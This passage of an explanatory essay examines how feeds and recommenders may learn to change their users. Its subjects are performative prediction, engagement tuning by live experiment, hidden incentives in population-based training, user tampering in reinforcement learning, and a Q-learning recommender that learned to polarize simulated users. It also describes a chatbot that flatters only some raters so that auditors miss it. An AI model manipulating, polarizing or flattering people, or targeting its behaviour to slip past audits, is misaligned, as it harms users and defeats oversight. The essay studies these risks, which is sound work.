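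A guardrail can exclude a post regardless of its predicted engagement, whereas enough engagement can always offset a negative weight in a weighted sum. Post C lost 0.60 points for its 2% chance of a block and fell to 0.70. If its chance of a reply rose from 0.12 to 0.15, it would score 1.00 and come first, even though its chance of a block hadn't changed. X's feed uses negative weights and also has filters that remove some posts whatever their score.

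Even a veto can miss harm that accumulates across a feed, because it applies to one release at a time. Suppose the chance of some harm is 1% if the system shows nothing, and a single post would raise it to 1.5%. The log-odds rise by about 0.41, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 lets the post through. If ten such posts each raised the log-odds by the same amount, the chance of harm would reach about 38%, even though each post had passed.

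*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* recognises this problem. It notes that many individually acceptable releases could add up to a larger effect, and it sets a separate limit for the whole deployment. Designers would have to check or assume that the total effect stays within that limit. The paper's theorems do not cover the safety of agentic scaffolds.

The experiment on X looks like an example of this accumulation. Each post probably changed few people's opinion of Zelensky, and part of the effect seems to have come through accounts that people started following during the experiment. The weights Twitter had published a few months earlier valued types of engagement, not political subjects, so nobody could have worked out the shift in opinion from them. Finding it took a randomised comparison on real users, and companies run the same kind of comparison to set the weights.

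## Retraining and choosing versions by their effect on users

Besides adjusting the weights, companies retrain the predictor on new logs. They also compare versions of the whole feed on live users and keep whichever does better. Both processes are feedback loops, because what people saw last week affects which feed they get next week. Retraining can change what people like, but of the two, only live experiments can favour a version because it made such a change.

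### Retraining on logs that the feed has shaped

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a loan applicant to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Its other examples include recommendations, which shape people's preferences and therefore what they consume.

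Textbook machine learning assumes that data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that result from deploying a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself:

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ loss of θ on D(θₛ) ]

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when every model faces the data that it would produce:

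θₒ = arg min over θ of E[ loss of θ on D(θ) ]

Stability is defined by comparing models on one fixed set of data, whereas under optimality the data changes with the model. A model can therefore be optimal partly because it makes people easier to predict.

A feed with two topics can illustrate the difference, using numbers that fit an example in the paper. Suppose a reader would normally like 60% of football posts and 40% of cooking posts. The feed gives more prominence to posts with high forecasts, and the reader grows fonder of whatever is prominent. If the forecast for football is f, the true chance of a like is

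p = 0.60 + 0.25 × (f − 0.50).

Cooking mirrors football, so we only need to follow football. The first model forecasts 0.60. Deploying it raises the true rate to 0.625, so the next model forecasts 0.625, which raises the rate to 0.631. Each round of retraining closes three quarters of the remaining gap, and the forecast settles at 0.633, where it matches what the reader does. This is the stable model, because its forecast stays correct after deployment, just as the traffic forecast of 0.5 stayed correct after drivers saw it.

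Perdomo and colleagues measure loss by the average squared error, which equals p(1 − p) + (p − f)². The first term comes from randomness that no forecast can remove, and the second comes from forecasting a rate of f when the true rate is p.

| Model | Forecast | True rate after deployment | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.2350 |
| Stable | 0.633 | 0.633 | 0.2322 |
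| Optimal | 0.700 | 0.650 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though its forecast is five points too high. The exaggerated forecast makes the reader's behaviour more one-sided, which reduces the error from randomness by more than the wrong forecast adds. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that an optimal model need not be the best one for the data that results from using it. Here a forecast of 0.65 would fit that data better than the optimal model's 0.70 does.

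Plain retraining would therefore undo the exaggeration. If a company deployed the optimal model and then retrained on the resulting logs, the new forecast would be 0.65, and later forecasts would fall back towards 0.633. The training algorithm compares candidate models on existing logs, which no candidate can change. It never calculates how the data would have differed under another model, so a candidate doesn't score better for making the reader more predictable.

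Retraining still changes the reader, who ends up liking 63.3% of football posts and 36.7% of cooking posts, but nothing in the process selected for that change. If the reader instead grew tired of prominent topics, so that 0.25 became −0.25, retraining would settle on a forecast of 0.58 for football. The retrained forecast moves with the reader's taste, whichever way it shifts. The optimal model would forecast only 0.567 in that case, because showing less football keeps the reader's taste for it at 0.583 rather than 0.58. The optimal model pushes the reader towards predictability in both cases, as one would expect of a system with predictability as a goal.

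Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss function is well behaved and people respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Otherwise, it may cycle between models. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model's forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

They also prove, under similar conditions, that stable and optimal models lie close together when people respond weakly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, focus more on cases where the two are far apart, and develop methods for finding the optimal model directly. This is an improvement for a bank that wants accurate forecasts, but a step backwards for anyone who wants a predictor that doesn't favor some outcomes over others, because the new objective rewards steering outcomes,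 as in the example of the two coins.

The theory assumes that deploying the same model always produces the same data. This simplification matters a lot for feeds, because a reader's tastes today depend on months of earlier recommendations. The theory separates the two standards well, but it can't predict how much a real feed will change its users' tastes.

### Choosing versions by live experiment

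The operator of the toy feed could run a live experiment to find out whether a reply should count for 1 or for 10.

1. The operator picks a metric, such as the share of readers who open the app on the fourteenth day, and some limits, such as no increase in blocked accounts.
2. It assigns a million readers at random to each version. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a large difference between them has to come from the versions.
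3. It runs both versions for two weeks. On the last day, 40.0% of readers open the app if replies count for 1, and 40.3% if they count for 10. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.07 percentage points, so this one is very unlikely to be luck.
4. It applies a launch rule, for example that a version goes to everyone if it clearly raises the metric and stays within the limits.
5. The winner becomes the baseline for the next experiment.

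Under the launch rule, a version gets credit when more readers come back, whatever the reason. They may have found the posts more interesting, or two weeks of arguments may have left them anxious to see who had answered. Like the search for a performatively optimal model, a live experiment evaluates each version on the users that version has produced, but it measures engagement instead of accuracy.

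The gains that companies look for can be tiny. *LiRank* (2024), a paper on LinkedIn's ranking models, reports a live test of a method that gives the feed more chance to try items for which its predictions are uncertain. The method raised the number of professionals using LinkedIn each day by 0.06%. If half of all members visited on a typical day, that would be three extra visitors per 10,000 members, and a test using one day's data would need about 21 million members in each group to distinguish the gain from chance. But a hundred gains of this size would compound to about 6%.

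Selection can affect parts of the system other than the ranking formula. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) describes a live experiment at Facebook on six parameters of an indexer, the component that gathers items for a model to rank. *piRank* (2022) describes a Facebook Search ranking function with around 20 components, too many for engineers to tune all the weights by hand. Tuning them improved one of the company's search metrics by 1.23%.

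### Letting software choose the weights

Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*, explain how Facebook automated this kind of tuning for its News Feed. A team chooses one outcome to maximise, for example a measure of meaningful interactions, and three to five others that must not fall below a limit. It also chooses which weights may vary and how far. Software then does the following:

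1. It tries 20 sets of weights on live users and 100 sets in a simulator.
2. It fits a statistical model, called a Gaussian process, that estimates each outcome for weights nobody has tried yet, along with the uncertainty. The model assumes that similar weights have similar effects.
3. It picks 30 new sets of weights with a high expected improvement over the best acceptable set so far. A set with a 30% chance of gaining 1% and no chance of gaining anything otherwise has an expected improvement of 0.3%.
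4. It runs all 30 in the simulator, updates its estimates, and tries the most promising 8 to 10 on live users.
5. It repeats the last three steps, and returns the best set that it has observed on live users.

The simulator replays stored sessions with different weights and adds up the engagement predictor's forecasts, such as the expected number of comments. Letham and Bakshy found that its results correlated with those of live tests but were too biased to replace them. It usually overestimated effects, probably because people have limited time and attention. It also left out how one session changes the next. Live tests include this influence, so the software can select weights based on effects on people that the predictor doesn't forecast.

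In one case the software tuned 13 weights subject to three limits, using 40 live tests and 160 simulated ones. Engineers had already tuned the existing weights by hand. Most of the first 20 sets of weights the software tried broke a limit, and none of the others improved on the engineers' choice. The two later batches did significantly better, and more of their sets stayed within the limits. Four other searches, each over 10 to 20 weights, gave similar results with 40 to 50 live tests.

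Staff still choose the objective, the limits and the range of each weight, but the tuner sets how many likes a reply is worth. If readers began to respond differently to replies, the tuner would set different weights without staff having to change it. By Kenton and colleagues' adaptation test, the tuner and its live tests together are directed at the chosen outcome.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) notes that the same technique can maximise long-term metrics and run its own data-gathering experiments. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) goes further by simulating software that picks separate ranking weights for each user and revises them over five rounds. With separate weights for each user, an auditor could no longer tell what the feed favours by reading a single list.

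### Hidden incentives to change the users

David Krueger, whose later account of danger Bengio drew on for his three conditions, studied how this sort of selection affects a learner that is only supposed to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) start from a recommender whose owners judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score better by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that a system causes in its own data. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there.

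They built two simple environments, which they call unit tests, to find out which training methods keep the incentive hidden. In one, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is 0. But if it forecasts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other is always 0 on the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a learner that always forecasts 0 has an average total squared error of 2 per step. A learner that always forecasts 0.51 for the first number and 0 for the second has an average total of about 1.26, all of it from the first number.

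Ordinary training passes this test. It adjusts each forecast to reduce the error on the current step, where forecasting 0.51 only does harm.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. In these tests, it scored each learner on the last step of the interval, so a learner that had already removed the randomness from its environment scored well and got copied. With large populations, learners often ended up making the dishonest forecast, although the loss function hadn't changed.

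The other unit test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| | Cooperated last time | Defected last time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates now | 0 | −1 |
| Defects now | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Defecting always earns half a point more on the current step, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward. Krueger and colleagues set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should defect every time. Learners without population-based training almost always defected, but many of those with it learned to cooperate, especially when populations were larger and rounds of copying were more frequent.

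Some failed even when copying took place after every step, which is surprising because the time horizon for selection is then no longer than the learner's. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, which tends to put it in a good position. A steady cooperator therefore scores higher on any single step, earning 0 while a steady defector earns −1/2.

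Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, an outer algorithm that maximises total reward over an interval replaced population-based training, and learners cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step. The second used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, with no outer selection. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, because its estimates did not separate the value of an action from the effect of the state that usually came with it. This result depended on a particular starting point. With ordinary starting points, the learner always defected.

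### Why swapping environments worked in one place and not another

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner moves on before it can benefit from what it has changed. The next learner gets the benefit instead, so selection no longer favours the one that made the change. In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 with copying after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

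Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on an article. Users become more interested in the top article's topic, and more or less likely to return depending on how much that article interested them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, which copied the most accurate learners every 10 steps.

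Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users and their interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the extra change, because above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with selection caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60%, they caused less. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

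Context swapping made no significant difference to the speed or size of these changes when combined with population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly hindered learning. In the unit tests, every copy of the environment has the same best answer, so moving a learner between copies does no harm. In the news simulation, the 20 groups of users start out identical and then diverge, so a learner fitted to one group is moved to another with different tastes. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't suit this setting.

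The simulation can't show how much real platforms change their users. Its designers say they built the shifts in, and the results held only when the mix of users could change faster than their interests. No replication from 2025 or 2026 seems to be available. The experiments do establish that adding selection to a training process can change what its learners pursue, even if the loss function stays the same and measures only accuracy.

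### What the training-based test allows

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows a company to use logs that its earlier predictor influenced in a later training run, as long as the new dataset still contains the earlier one. A feed retrained only on last month's clicks would not meet this condition, and its training data would no longer show what readers were like before the feed influenced them. The paper also calls for a predictor to treat released outputs as interventions, so a log should record that the feed showed post B, not only that somebody replied to it.

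Continuous updating is harder to classify. The paper rules out a loop in which a model's own deployed outputs generate the gradients used to adjust it in training. A predictor that updates after every click comes close to this, because there is no separate, later training run that uses the new observations.

The ban on choosing predictors by live experiment also rules out population-based training in the news simulation, because that method measures accuracy on users whom the learners have already changed. It rules out the methods of Miller and colleagues for the same reason.

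The ban covers the predictor but not the ranking weights, so a company could train its predictor by the rules and then let software tune the weights for engagement. The predictor would still meet the condition, but the feed as a whole would have been selected for its effects on people. The paper lists criteria for choices made outside the predictor, and measured engagement isn't among them.

Companies can also set weights without comparing versions on live users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* describes work on Twitter that treated a click on "see less often" as a reliable sign that a user disliked something. The researchers then used the statistical links between those clicks and other actions to infer how much a like or a share should count. Somebody still had to choose the button as the standard, but the method doesn't favor feeds that change their users.

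### The reply that experiments are short

Most of this selection happens over days or weeks. A defender of feeds could say that the process can only select for short-term effects, because a version isn't chosen for making people dependent on it a year later.

This is partly right. Once a company launches a winning version to everyone, that version has already changed the people in both groups of the next experiment. Its slower effects are then the same in both groups and cancel out. The launch works rather like context swapping, since later versions benefit from the changes the earlier one made in users.

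The result of an experiment can depend on how the company assigns users to versions. Suppose a new version reduces a person's viewing by one minute on the day they use it but increases it by three minutes the next day. If each person keeps the same version for two weeks, people with the new version watch two minutes more per day than the others after the first day, and the company launches it. If the company instead reassigns everyone at random each morning, half of each group used the new version the day before. Both groups then get the same average increase of a minute and a half, so the new version appears only to reduce viewing by one minute, and the company rejects it.

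Krueger and colleagues didn't test randomly reassigning a shared population of users to groups each day. Doing this might avoid the problem they had in the news simulation, because each day's groups would be fresh random samples of the same people and couldn't become more different over time. But a company that wants to measure return visits has a good reason to keep its groups fixed.

Even a two-week experiment captures effects over a much longer period than the predictor's loss, which covers only one reaction to one post. The experiment's results reflect any change that the version made to people's habits during those two weeks. In the news simulation, selection every 10 steps was enough to increase the change in users, although each learner was trained only to predict the next click.

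Companies also try to predict effects that appear after their experiments end. Letham and Bakshy say that parts of Facebook's formula may target surrogates, which are quickly measurable outcomes that the company expects to improve long-term ones. If people who open the app on day 14 usually still use it a year later, a company can choose the version that brings more people back on day 14 and hope that more of them will still use it after a year. But a version that brings people back to finish an argument may not keep them that long. Selecting by a surrogate therefore accounts for long-term effects only to the extent that the surrogate reliably predicts them.

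The reply shows a limit on what live experiments can select for, but short-term goals are still goals. To optimize its feed for effects many months away, a company needs very long experiments, a surrogate measure it trusts, or a training objective that counts later rewards directly.

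## Reinforcement learning for long-term engagement

Reinforcement learning provides an objective that counts later rewards directly. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, describe how they set one up at YouTube. The state is the user's condition, as far as the system can infer it from the videos they have watched. The action is the next recommendation. The reward is a number that reflects what the user does with it, and a video that the user doesn't click earns zero. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which in the usual discounted form is

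R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current recommendation, r₁ is the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how much weight later rewards get. If γ is 0, only the reaction to the current post matters, as in the toy feed's ranking formula.

### Two visits instead of one

Suppose a reader opens the toy feed twice. With weights of 1 for likes and replies, post A scores 0.21 and post B scores 0.13. But seeing B changes the reader, perhaps because it starts an argument they want to follow, so the next post like B scores 0.60. Posts like A always score 0.21.

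| First visit | Second visit | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.42 |
| A | B | 0.34 |
| B | A | 0.34 |
| B | B | 0.73 |

A feed that maximises the reward from each visit separately shows A twice and earns a total of 0.42, while one that maximises the total shows B twice and earns 0.73. Both feeds can use the same weights and the same forecasts of how readers will react. Discounting the second visit by a factor γ changes the result only if γ is below about 0.21, where 0.13 + 0.60γ equals 0.21 + 0.21γ.

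The two-step feed shows B, which lowers the first-visit score by 0.08, because B changes the reader in a way that raises the score later. This is an instrumental incentive, a reason to change something in the world for the sake of a later reward. The calculation is the same whether B starts a quarrel or is the first lesson of a chess course, because the reward has no term for whether the reader welcomes the change.

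### Learning from other systems' logs

Chen and colleagues trained YouTube's recommender on logs from earlier recommenders, because YouTube can't find out how somebody reacts to a video without showing it to them. They used REINFORCE, which adds up the rewards that followed each logged recommendation and raises the probability of making that recommendation in the same state in proportion to the total.

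The logs contain mostly the items that earlier systems showed most often, which distorts what the new policy learns. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items whose rewards run from 1 to 10. The old policy shows item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without a correction, training settles on showing each item with a probability proportional to its reward times its past exposure. Items 5 and 6 then get about 14% each, and item 10, the best one, gets less than 5%. The correction multiplies each update by the new policy's probability of showing the item divided by the old policy's. With this weight, the new policy learns to show item 10 every time.

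Another change accounts for YouTube showing a page of videos at once, so a good video only has to appear somewhere on the page. If the system draws 16 times, a video with a 20% chance per draw already appears on 97% of pages. Training then mostly stops raising that video's probability, which leaves room for other good videos.

Chen and colleagues tested each change on live users.

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos viewed |
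|---|---|---|
| Add data from partly random recommendations | +0.07% | |
| Correct for what earlier systems showed | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Account for a page of several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

Each improved system became the control for the next test, so the gains can't be added together, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. The gains also don't measure the value of looking further ahead, because both versions in each comparison used the same reward, which the team summed over 4 to 10 hours. The recommender was only one of many components that nominated videos, and a separate model ranked the nominations.

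A recommender trained on stored logs can learn to pursue engagement without interacting with live users during training, because its objective gives more credit to recommendations that brought more engagement. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues relies partly on a static dataset to keep a predictor from gaining by changing the world, but a static dataset isn't enough here. The 2026 rules for Scientist AI address this case more clearly because their ban also covers predicted consequences.

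The YouTube system's planning was also limited. To keep the estimates stable, Chen and colleagues corrected for the recommendation being evaluated but not for the ones after it. In the toy feed, if the old system always showed A second, the estimate from its logs is 0.34 for starting with B and 0.42 for starting with A, so A looks better. Starting with B would get the higher estimate only if the old system had followed B with B more than about a fifth of the time.

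Repeated retraining can get around this. The system first learns to show B to readers who have just seen B. In the next round of logs, an initial B is worth 0.73, so the system starts showing it to everyone. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) more directly applies the correction across several successive recommendations. Its recommender also learns only from logs that another policy produced.

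### Long-term value in YouTube's ranker

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) provides a better test of the longer horizon. YouTube's homepage ranker had been scoring videos partly by their predicted immediate engagement. The team replaced this prediction with an estimate of long-term value and left the network's structure, inputs and other predictions unchanged.

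Their method, SlateQ, learns from pairs of consecutive homepage visits. The training target for a clicked video is the engagement it brought, plus the average long-term value of the videos on the next page, weighted by how likely the user is to click each one. SlateQ learns a value for each video rather than for each possible page, because choosing just three videos from 20 already gives 1,140 possible pages. The ranker then multiplies a video's chance of a click by its estimated long-term value.

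People return to the homepage at irregular intervals, so the discount depends on elapsed time. A reward that arrives t days later has weight γ^(t/c), where c sets the time scale. If the weight halves every day, the toy feed picks B only for readers who come back within about 2.3 days. The real system stopped counting rewards after a fixed number of days.

Ie and colleagues tested the new ranker for three weeks on a small share of users, against a highly tuned production model that optimised immediate engagement. Sessions under the new ranker had significantly more engagement time throughout, though the paper's text gives no percentage. This is good evidence that a longer horizon can raise engagement on a real platform, but it doesn't establish how. The new ranker might have found better videos or made people more dependent on the site, and either would lengthen sessions.

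The paper's simulation illustrates the more welcome explanation. Compared with random recommendations, a recommender with a short horizon raised total engagement per session by 4.5%, and the best long-horizon version raised it by 9.7%. The long-horizon versions recommended higher-quality documents, which made sessions longer. A policy trained for long-term engagement therefore learns to recommend good documents if those are what keep people coming back.

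Facebook has experimented with using deep Q-learning to adjust its notifications. This method uses a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each action. The choice of method suggests at least some planning over several steps, but a rule that handled one notification at a time might have worked as well.

Reinforcement learning does not always involve a long horizon. If a reward model like the one behind Kuaishou's OneRec scores only users' reactions to the list on the screen, the training horizon is no longer than that of an ordinary ranking formula.

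### User tampering

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) formally defines "user tampering", its name for the concern that a recommender will change people because doing so increases its reward. The paper begins with two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because politics interests her, and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. Something outside the records, which Kasirzadeh and Evans write as θ, affects what happens next.

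They represent the situation with a causal influence diagram. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards, and arrows connect causes to effects. Two kinds of path lead from a recommendation to a reward:

- recommendation → recorded behaviour → reward
- recommendation → θ → later behaviour → later reward

The diagram shows two paths from the recommender's decisions to its reward. The designers want it to use the upper path, showing people things they will click on. The lower path runs through the user's interests, θ. Because θ lies between a decision and a reward, the diagram contains what researchers call an instrumental control incentive on θ. If some change to θ would also raise the expected reward, the recommender has an instrumental goal to cause that change, and Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering learnable.

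A learnable strategy is not always learned, so they add a second definition. It compares two policies from the same training process, one trained in the real world and the other in a world where recommendations have no effect on later interests. If the real-world policy makes a different recommendation from the other policy in any state, it exploits user tampering. This is very close to the adaptation test for agents, applied to a change in the link between recommendations and interests. The two-step toy feed exploits tampering by this definition, because if B had no effect on the reader, B would earn only 0.13 on the second visit too, and the feed would show A.

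The definition is broad enough to include a feed that shows the chess lesson. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) objects to counting all such influence as manipulation. A program that orders maths exercises to improve learning has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it. The paper suggests that manipulation may also depend on whether the influence is covert, whether it is harmful, and whether the system reliably acts on its incentive.

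### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a simulation in which tampering could increase clicks. A recommender shows one user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. When the recommender shows a partisan user a post from the opposing side, the user becomes more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on field research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

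The recommender used Q-learning and was trained on five kinds of user. Its state consisted of six counters that recorded how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. It had no information about opinions or polarization.

The recommender learned a three-phase strategy for left-wing users. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's type. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, although few got clicks. In the second half, it returned to left-wing posts, which the user was now more likely to click. For right-wing users, it did the same with left and right swapped. The centrist user, whose interests it couldn't usefully change, mostly got centrist posts. The same pattern appeared with types of user that weren't in the training data.

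The timing makes sense because showing a right-wing post to the strong-left user loses 0.3 expected clicks, which later posts have to make up for. To increase total expected clicks, it must raise the chance of a click on each remaining post by more than 1.5 percentage points if 20 posts remain, or by more than 15 points if only two remain.

A crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the one that had got the most clicks, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that tampering wasn't necessary for a good score, and find it worrying that training produced it anyway. But about a third of the random posts came from the opposing side and so polarized users by accident, so the comparison doesn't show that a recommender that didn't change users' views would have earned as much.

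The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find such a strategy from clicks alone. It provides very little evidence about whether any platform's algorithm has done so, because its designers built in the effect that makes the strategy work. A real system would have to find a smaller effect among millions of posts. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built a follow-up simulation in which the operator deliberately rewards the recommender for changing users' beliefs. Sparr says it is not meant to prove that tampering is happening now, or even that current systems could do it.

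### Estimating and penalizing changes in preference

Company staff could try to predict such effects before releasing a recommender. In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose to do this with records that platforms already have:

1. Train a model on stored histories to predict which item a person will pick from a page. The model first estimates the person's current preferences and then derives the pick from them.
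2. Let the new recommender choose a page for a simulated person, and let the model choose that person's pick.
3. Add the page and the pick to the history, and repeat for as many steps as needed.
4. Average over many simulated people to see where the recommender would move their preferences.

They then need a standard for which changes are acceptable. They treat a few kinds of change as relatively safe and flag anything that departs from them, without trying to define good changes. One standard is people's initial preferences. Another is "natural" drift, which they approximate by how preferences would develop if a recommender showed items at random. For each standard, they ask how much people with those preferences would have valued the items that the recommender got users to choose. Adding these values to ordinary engagement gives a penalized objective.

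The test used simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. Users in some regions of the circle chose less randomly, which made them easier to engage. The table gives the average total over ten steps for three recommenders.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
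| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The reinforcement learner moved nearly everyone to one part of the circle. It got the most engagement, but with items that the same people would have given a slightly negative value before they used it. The short-horizon recommender shifted users in the same direction, but less. The penalized version got about 30% less engagement and kept users much closer to both standards. It was trained on the sum of the three columns, so its good scores mainly show that the training worked.

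In practice, a company would have to calculate all this from an estimated model of its users. The estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worse one, which is a problem for a safety check. An unpenalized recommender trained on simulated people had an estimated combined score of 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The penalized recommender's estimated score of 15.15 was close to its true score of 15.52.

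This is a simulation too, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose the set-up so that a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive. They also had to assume they knew roughly how preferences lead to choices. With real users, nobody can observe the true preferences to check the estimates.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

In *Human Compatible*, Russell claims that feeds learn to make users more predictable. This claim is much stronger because it is about systems already in use. He argues that people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so an algorithm built to maximise clicks learns to shift people's preferences towards the extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

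The argument depends on both predictability and clicks, because a recommender trained to get clicks would gain only from some kinds of predictability. Suppose a reader will click on exactly one of two posts, and the feed can show only one. If the reader is equally likely to choose either post, the feed gets a click half the time. If the reader's tastes become so one-sided that they would choose the same post 90% of the time, the feed can get a click 90% of the time. But a reader who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and produces no clicks.

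The argument also depends on a long enough horizon. A system that maximises the chance that someone clicks on the post in front of them gives no weight to later clicks, so it would not sacrifice a click today to get more of them. YouTube's 2018 system counted later rewards, but only for 4 to 10 hours. If changing someone's politics takes months, most of the resulting clicks fall outside that period. Selection between versions of a system could favour slower effects, but that is a different mechanism from planning by the algorithm.

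Even a system with a long horizon might not learn to change what people want. Doing so is hard, so any gain could be tiny compared with noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. If an earlier post raises a reader's later chance of a click from 20% to 21%, detecting the effect with reasonable confidence takes about 26,000 readers in each of two groups. That isn't many for a site with around a billion users, but the system also has to identify which of hundreds of earlier posts caused the increase.

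Some apparent changes in users' preferences are only changes in what they know about. If YouTube introduces someone to a channel, they may reliably click on its later videos. This makes their behaviour more predictable, but they may only have learned that the channel exists.

Russell and his co-authors wrote in the 2022 paper on preference shifts that nobody had yet measured how much systems manipulate preferences in practice. The 2023 experiment on X found that a ranked feed can change political attitudes, but it did not show that the system chose posts because those changes would bring clicks. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues say the spread of angry posts and clickbait is some evidence that systems can learn to exploit people. They also note that other causes, such as what people choose to post, could produce the same pattern, and that the systems' incentive may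 extend no further than the next click.

Confirming Russell's claim would take several pieces of evidence about the same system. A company could train two copies of a long-horizon recommender on the same logs, but for one copy shuffle the later rewards among readers who had started in similar states, so that no recommendation was credited with its effect on the person who saw it. If both copies then chose the same posts, the recommender would not be exploiting its effects on people. Different choices might still have a harmless explanation, such as avoiding posts that tire readers out.

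The company would then have to assign people at random to the two copies for months and measure their preferences outside the feeds, for example with surveys. Russell's account predicts that the preferences of people who used the ordinary copy would change, and that these people would become easier to predict and click more as a result. Finding only a change in preferences would confirm that feeds influence people, which the field experiments already suggest.

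Outside researchers can't run this test on a platform's own system. Carroll and colleagues point out that nearly all popular recommenders are proprietary, and that a company has little reason to publish evidence of its own manipulation. These obstacles are partly why the claim remains plausible in principle but unconfirmed for any real feed.

### Training on approval

The same incentive can arise in chatbots, where the reward may be a person's rating of an answer. Developers often train a model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the chatbot to score well on it. The 2023 paper argues that without other constraints, this gives the chatbot an incentive to win approval by any available means. For example, it might use a confident tone that misleads raters into approving a wrong answer, or emojis that appeal to their emotions.

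A system can be rewarded for flattering or misleading users even when its horizon is short. If flattery improves the rating of the answer that contains it, the reward arrives in one step. Keeping a feed's horizon short would not discourage misleading headlines either, because they get clicks immediately. A short horizon does remove the reward for strategies that need many steps, such as making someone dependent on an app.

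Feedback from individual users can also reward treating people differently. Suppose 95 out of 100 users rate an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while the other five rate them at 0.3 and 0.9. A chatbot that is honest with everyone gets an average rating of 0.775, and one that flatters everyone gets 0.615. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets 0.805 by flattering only the five. An auditor who sampled a few conversations at random would probably see only honest ones. The simulated news recommender did something similar when it used its first few posts to identify which users it could usefully polarize.

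### Removing the path through the user

One proposed remedy is to change the objective so that the system gets no reward for influencing the user. Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt developed this approach, called path-specific objectives. According to the 2023 paper on manipulation, designers first identify a "delicate state", the aspects of a person that the system should have no incentive to change, such as beliefs or moods. They then specify a natural distribution for it, which describes how those aspects would develop without interference.

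In the tampering diagram, this means scoring a recommendation by the path through recorded behaviour and ignoring the path through the reader's interests. In the toy feed, the designers would calculate the second visit as if B had left the reader unchanged. Showing B twice would then count as 0.26 and showing A twice as 0.42, so the feed would show A. In principle it could still show B to a reader whose interests had changed for other reasons, because the score would leave out only the changes caused by the feed's own recommendations.

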